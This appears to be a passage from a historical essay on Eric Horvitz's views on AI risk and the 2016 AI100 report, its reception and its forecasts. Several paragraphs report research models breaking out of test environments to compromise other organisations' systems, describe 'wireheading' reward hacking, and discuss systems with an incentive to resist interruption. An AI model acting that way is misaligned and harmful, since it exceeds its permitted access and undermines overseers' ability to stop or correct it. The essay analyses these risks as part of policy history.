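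An earlier experiment tested how far AI could carry out research on its own. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes The AI Scientist, a system that produced a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, out of three submitted. However, one such workshop in 2025 accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The system's failures included naive ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations. These results are already old for such a fast-moving field, and the researchers cautioned that machine-learning methods often go from clearly flawed to better than human within a few years.

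The complexity argument is a fair reason to expect diminishing returns at some point, but it gives little reason to think they will set in before machines overtake people. The evidence so far does not settle the timing either.

### Danger without great intelligence

Dietterich and Horvitz pointed out a danger that would remain even if an intelligence explosion were proved impossible. Somebody might give an autonomous system access to a device that synthesises biologically active molecules, to large parts of the financial markets, or to major weapons. They also listed "generalized task markets", a subject Horvitz had published on in 2010, where a system could find people and machines to do work for it. Without careful oversight and failsafe mechanisms, they wrote, such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

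For example, if a hypothetical trading program makes 1,000 bad trades a second, each losing $100, and its operators need ten minutes to notice and stop it, the loss is $60 million. That loss depends on how much the program has access to, how fast it acts and how long people take to intervene, not on how intelligent it is. The complexity argument does not address this risk because it limits only how intelligent a system can become.

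Stephen Smith made a similar point in AAAI's 2016 submission to the White House, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* excerpts. Smith warned that AI makes decisions faster and on a broader scale than people can monitor, and suggested that government consider limiting that speed and scale in some settings. He also wrote that losing control of an AI system is "no different from" losing control of any other autonomous system. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* helped start the debate, submitted a research agenda that implied the opposite. One of its topics was how to keep a learning system from having an incentive to resist interruption. A runaway trading program has no such incentive, so its owners can switch it off once they notice the problem. If a system does have that incentive, faster monitoring and emergency switches may fail.

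Recent incidents support the concern about temporary loss of control more than the fear of an intelligence explosion. According to Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the labs for reporting this, but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it.

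### Pittsburgh, the Senate and the Partnership on AI

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Carnegie Mellon University held a public workshop in Pittsburgh on safety and control for AI. Horvitz spoke at an exploratory technical meeting on 27 June, the day before the workshop, according to the programme in Carnegie Mellon's *Recorded Sessions* (2016). His talk was titled *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence*.

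An audience member's notes give some idea of the talk. Horvitz recommended running several models side by side, so that one might reveal a problem another had missed. He discussed "wireheading", in which a learning system finds a way to trigger its own reward without doing the task, and thought that systems could guard against it by analysing themselves. He then called superintelligence the elephant in the room, to some amusement. He said that scientists would have to engage with the concerns of the public and of worried experts, but did not say whether he thought those concerns were reasonable.

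In its own report that October, the White House concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It still recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. Horvitz had reached much the same practical position in 2015, that most of the effort should go to present risks and some to the distant one.

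He testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 November, at a hearing that the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) presented as the first on AI. His written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), quantified the benefits, which the framing memo had not done. One study had estimated that preventable errors in American hospitals killed more than 250,000 patients a year, and another had put the figure at more than 400,000. He thought AI systems that catch such errors could save tens of thousands of lives. He gave no similar estimate for the risks.

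In the section on safety, Horvitz mentioned attacks and harm from actions that a system has not considered, but did not name superintelligence or loss of control. He also reported, without comment, fears that smart systems might modify "their own operating parameters and machinery". He treated all of these risks as directions for research. He recommended proving limits on a system's behaviour, monitoring it as it runs, and borrowing failsafe designs from other branches of engineering. He also described methods that could assure safe operation "at a specified tolerated probability of failure" if the system's assumptions about the world hold.

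This is more precise than the January demand for "a high degree of assurance" because it makes assurance a number that someone can set and inspect. Horvitz did not say who should set it. He suggested that formal industry standards on ethical questions might make sense as experience grew, as long as they did not impede innovation. His silence on superintelligence probably reflects the audience more than a loss of interest, since the AI100 slides he presented in December still listed loss of control as a topic.

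At the hearing Horvitz spoke for Microsoft, but he was also founding co-chair of the Partnership on AI. AI scientists from companies, universities and non-profit research centres had founded it that year to discuss the responsible development of AI and make recommendations. His January 2015 forecast had relied on people being careful while their companies competed. The Partnership partly filled that gap by giving rivals and their critics a place to agree on good practice, but it could not compel a company to follow its recommendations when a competitor was about to release something first.

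Horvitz had more influence inside Microsoft. Also in 2016, he and Brad Smith, the company's chief counsel, set up a committee called Aether to review the ethics of the company's AI. In the Masters of Scale podcast *Flourishing in the age of AI*, Horvitz said that internal reviews had covered hundreds of cases and had sometimes stopped projects. Reviewers looked for possible physical or psychological harm, effects on people's access to services such as loans and healthcare, and threats to human rights. These reviews are the best example of the proactive care he had predicted, though they bind only Microsoft.

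### Whether he has changed his mind

Horvitz does not appear to have publicly withdrawn his forecast that people will keep control. He neither repeats nor retracts it in his 2024 essay or in the podcast. In the podcast, he named disinformation and biosecurity as his two main concerns and called them "short to midterm concerns". He was thinking of malevolent people who use AI, for example to design new toxins. The Tech (2025) reported that he was still worried about biosecurity when he spoke at MIT in November 2025.

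His view of the technology has changed a good deal. In 2015 he and Dietterich saw little progress towards general intelligence. In the podcast Horvitz spoke of "increasingly general intelligence" and said that the power of neural networks had surprised him and many of his colleagues. According to TechRadar, he and West argued in a 2026 editorial that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works. Horvitz's website lists the editorial as *A Narrowing Window to Understand AI*.

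The loss of understanding matters most for his earlier argument. His optimism in 2015 rested largely on verification and sound engineering, which work best when engineers know how a system reaches its decisions. They knew this about the probabilistic systems of his early career. In the 2024 essay, Horvitz wrote that much of the detailed operation of generative models "remains a mystery". He called for urgent research into how they work and for policy to "understand, shape, and regulate" their effects. If that research falls behind, the safeguards he relied on in 2015 will be harder to build.

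## The first AI100 report, September 2016

The founders of AI100 had expected to spend several years shaping the project before anyone wrote a report. They gave up that plan within months because AI was entering daily life too quickly, Grosz and Stone recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018). The Standing Committee wrote a charge in the summer of 2015 and recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, to chair the Study Panel. The panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out on 1 September 2016.

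### The charge and the panel

The committee had considered a survey of AI's subfields, or a close study of one technology or one application. It chose daily life in cities in 2030, where the same people would encounter many AI technologies. It then narrowed the subject to a typical North American city, because the panel had too little time to cover cities everywhere adequately. The charge asked what advances were possible over fifteen years, how they might affect daily life, what science, engineering and law they would need, and how to guide them to benefit society. Grosz and Stone's summary of the charge does not refer to loss of control.

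Because the study focused on city life, it also excluded military uses. The committee said it did not mean to play down their importance, and Grosz and Stone expected later panels to take them up. The exclusion still left out one of the framing memo's topics, AI and warfare, and one of the dangers that Dietterich and Horvitz had described a year earlier, an autonomous system with access to major weapons.

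Stone's panel had seventeen members. Most were AI researchers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Milind Tambe, who had led a subgroup of the Asilomar panel. Others, such as Ryan Calo and Erik Brynjolfsson, came from law and economics. The panel held online discussions, drafted the sections in one intensive day at AAAI's conference in February 2016, and chose the main messages at a last meeting in July. They picked eight domains: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. For each domain, they looked at the previous fifteen years and the next fifteen. Grosz and Stone later conceded that the rush had left the panel less varied in discipline and geography than they wanted.

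Horvitz had funded the study and helped to set the charge, but he did not write the report, and its conclusions are the panel's rather than his. The panel was not completely separate from him, though. It thanked the committee for its "valuable input" and Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", and one panelist, Ece Kamar, worked at Microsoft Research.

### What the panel said about long-term risk

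The panel gave long-term risk a few sentences in a report of about fifty pages. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. It also thought it unlikely that near-term systems would choose on their own to hurt people, though people could certainly use AI to do harm.

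The panel saw no "general purpose" AI. Each application took years of specialised research, so a program's skill at one task did not imply skill at others. The panel also expected advances to arrive gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", which would give people time to adapt. But it thought a small improvement in methods, computing power or data could occasionally lead to a "game-changing" application.

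Nearly all of these statements have a time limit. The threat is not "imminent", the harmful systems are not "near-term", and the forecasts stop at 2030. A reader could accept all of them and still expect people to lose control of AI in 2045.

Preparation for human-level AI may need to begin long before its arrival is imminent. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already argued for early research without predicting early arrival. It said that human-level AI was unlikely to come within two decades, but that making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. If human-level AI is 40 years away and preparation takes 30, work has to begin within ten years. Throughout those ten years, a panel looking fourteen years ahead would correctly report that nothing was imminent.

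In the overview, the panel went further and wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". It gave no argument for the claim that such robots could probably never exist. The panel was also describing robots like those in films, whereas the serious worry is about software that is better than people at reaching goals, which does not need a body or others of its kind.

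The panel's argument about long-term goals also addresses only part of the danger. In Dietterich and Horvitz's example, a self-driving car endangers pedestrians while pursuing the short-term goal of getting to the airport.

The panel dealt with only one of the framing memo's questions about loss of control, whether it could happen, and, apart from the sentence about superhuman robots, only for the years up to 2030. It did not discuss how people might lose control or what research would help. This narrow scope was partly a result of the panel's charge and partly deliberate. Grosz and Stone explain that the panel wanted a sober assessment, so it gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. The panel's finding of "no cause for concern" was therefore the judgement of seventeen well-informed people who had mostly been studying other questions. A panel member writing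 for the Computing Research Association in October 2016 seemed to accept that the subject would return, and suggested that later studies might be "forced to wrestle" with the harder implications of more powerful AI.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Three weeks after the report appeared, Oren Etzioni, one of its authors and the head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in MIT Technology Review that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. He cited an anonymous one-question survey, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. AAAI had sent it on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of important work. The question gave Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it.

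Eighty of them, or 41%, replied. Nobody chose the next ten years. Six people (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) answered "never". AAAI had sent the question six months before the AI100 report came out, so the answers could not reflect it.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that these results did not support Etzioni's conclusion. Nobody had asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. Dafoe and Russell argued that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from answers about dates by treating 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years". A researcher who was sure that superintelligence would come in 40 years, and gave it a 15% chance of ending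 badly, would have chosen the same answer, and Etzioni would have counted that researcher among the unworried.

Etzioni had also complained that Bostrom relied on surveys of AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date, and that Etzioni's and Bostrom's surveys agreed anyway. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level AI to become even 50% likely. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom had also asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about danger. Of the 29 who replied, more than half saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity, but so few replies are weak evidence of what the field believed.

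Dafoe and Russell also responded to an argument close to one of Horvitz's. Etzioni had written that gloomy predictions often ignore the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because reactors might one day produce cheap electricity. The comparison is a fair objection to anyone who uses the benefits as a reason to ignore the risk, but it doesn't apply to Horvitz, who was also paying for research on the risks.

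In a response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, maintained that claims about risk should rest on data, and left the remaining disagreements for time to settle. Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point. The survey is decent evidence of when senior researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence, but it did not measure how dangerous they thought it would be. A hurried reader of the AI100 report can easily make the same mistake and take "not imminent" to mean "not a threat".

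### The policy recommendations

The AI100 panel recommended that governments at every level acquire technical expertise in AI and remove real or perceived obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI systems. It also recommended that public and private funders spend more on interdisciplinary studies of AI's effects on society.

The second is the most concrete. Some readings of American law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, left it unclear whether academics and journalists could lawfully take apart a company's AI system to see how it behaves. The panel thought this outside examination was essential for holding companies to account.

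The report's case for expertise also addresses a risk that the framing memo left out. In the memo, Horvitz had worried about the harm done by excessive fear. The panel pointed out that officials who don't understand AI may block a promising application, but they may also "simply take the word of industry technologists" and approve one that nobody has properly checked.

The panel was wary of regulation. It called inappropriate regulation "a tragic mistake" and said that poorly informed rules could stifle innovation or drive it abroad. Its consensus was that regulating "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and the risks differ from one field to another. It preferred separate rules for each industry, written by people who understood the software.

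The report used as evidence a study of privacy law by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who was also a member of the Standing Committee. Companies in Spain and France, which had strict and detailed rules, had concentrated on avoiding fines. Companies had taken more responsibility for privacy in the United States and Germany, which had combined vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement. This approach is a reasonable guide for problems that come up often, since regulators can watch what goes wrong and adjust, but a weaker one for a loss of control, where the first serious failure might be hard to reverse. It also assumes that risks belong to particular industries. If a single system can be used in many industries, rules written for each one may leave nobody responsible for the system itself.

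Grosz and Stone credit the AI100 report with helping to shape the White House's AI workshops and the reports that followed them.

### What Horvitz chose to present

When Horvitz presented the report that December, he put the panel's views on long-term risk on one slide, headed "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'". He quoted the sentences about an imminent threat and about machines with long-term goals, but left out the claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Both quoted sentences are limited to the near future, which is consistent with his earlier calls for research on the more distant future.

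Most of his slides covered nearer-term issues. He presented the findings on transport, healthcare, policing, legal liability and jobs, and the complaint that society was "underinvesting" in the study of AI's effects. He included the consensus against regulating AI in general, but not the phrase about a tragic mistake. He was slightly more insistent than the panel about his own research subject, systems that work well with people. The panel had observed that the field was shifting towards such systems, while he wrote of a "need to increase focus" on them.

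### The forecasts ten years on

The panel's description of AI as a set of specialised tools became outdated fastest. In 2018 Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI "science fiction", and explained that driving a car and folding laundry require very different algorithms. That is still a fair point about robots, but in software a single language model now writes programs, translates and answers legal questions. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), part of an annual survey that began as an offshoot of AI100, shows that AI systems had beaten the human baseline on several benchmarks by 2025.

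The forecast of gradual progress has held up less well than its wording suggests. On OSWorld, which tests whether an AI agent can carry out tasks on an ordinary computer, the best accuracy rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, compared with about 72% for people, according to the same AI Index. People have to adapt to what a system can do, however its techniques developed. The panel could reply that it had ruled out sudden jumps only "in the techniques themselves", and that engineers got these results largely by refining and enlarging existing methods. The panel member who wrote for the Computing Research Association had seen the same pattern in self-driving cars, where thirty years of steady research ended in a burst of progress that surprised the experts.

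The panel also expected researchers to return to older approaches to AI as they ran into the "inevitable limitations" of relying on deep learning alone, but it gave no date. Over the next decade, researchers instead trained ever larger deep learning models on more data and computing power, and AI100's third panel called this period "the scaling era". That panel now believes that scaling is reaching its limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. If so, the 2016 panel was right about the limits but did not indicate how far deep learning would advance first. The steep rise in OSWorld scores in 2025 is a reason to be cautious about announcing the limits even now.

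The panel was too optimistic about self-driving cars. It wrote that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace" and cited a forecast of wide adoption by 2020, but that year people still drove nearly all cars. The panel also expected traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete by 2030. It was more perceptive about partly automated cars. It doubted that the approach could last, because drivers who trust the car stop watching the road and are then least reliable when they have to take over. Dietterich and Horvitz had made the same point about pilots.

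The panel's forecasts about medicine and work are harder to judge because of their wording. The panel thought AI could improve the health of millions of people, but only if doctors and patients trusted it and regulatory and commercial obstacles were removed. A disappointing result would not refute this forecast, because the panel could blame the obstacles. It was more definite about medical scans. It expected machines to help sort scans by urgency or provide a second check by 2030, but did not expect radiology to be fully automated by then.

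The panel predicted that AI would "likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term". But replacing tasks can also lead to job losses. If ten people each spend 30% of their time on a task that a machine takes over, seven people can do the remaining work. Whether the other three lose their jobs depends on whether the employer finds more for them to do. The panel also warned that many people might eventually find their labour worth too little to pay for an acceptable standard of living.

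The forecast about long-term goals has partly held up. Agents that work through many steps on a computer are closer to pursuing goals than anything the panel had seen, though a person normally sets the goal and the agent stops when the task is done. The research models that broke out of their test environments did things their makers had not wanted, but that is not enough to show that they had lasting goals of their own. The panel has been right so far on the narrow question of whether AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

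### The later reports

The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out in September 2021 under the computer scientist Michael Littman. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (Smith, 2021) lists the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman among the report's authors, so this panel reached further beyond computer science than the first. Littman told The Brown Daily Herald (*AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, 2021) that public discussion had moved from excitement about the technology to concern about whether people would use it fairly and ethically. That concern would remain even if nobody ever lost control of AI.

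A third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, followed in autumn 2026, as Smith reported in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026). Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel. According to Constantin, the report concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that the public has had little say in how it develops. In 2016 the first panel had said that a "vigorous and informed debate" about how to steer AI was urgently needed.
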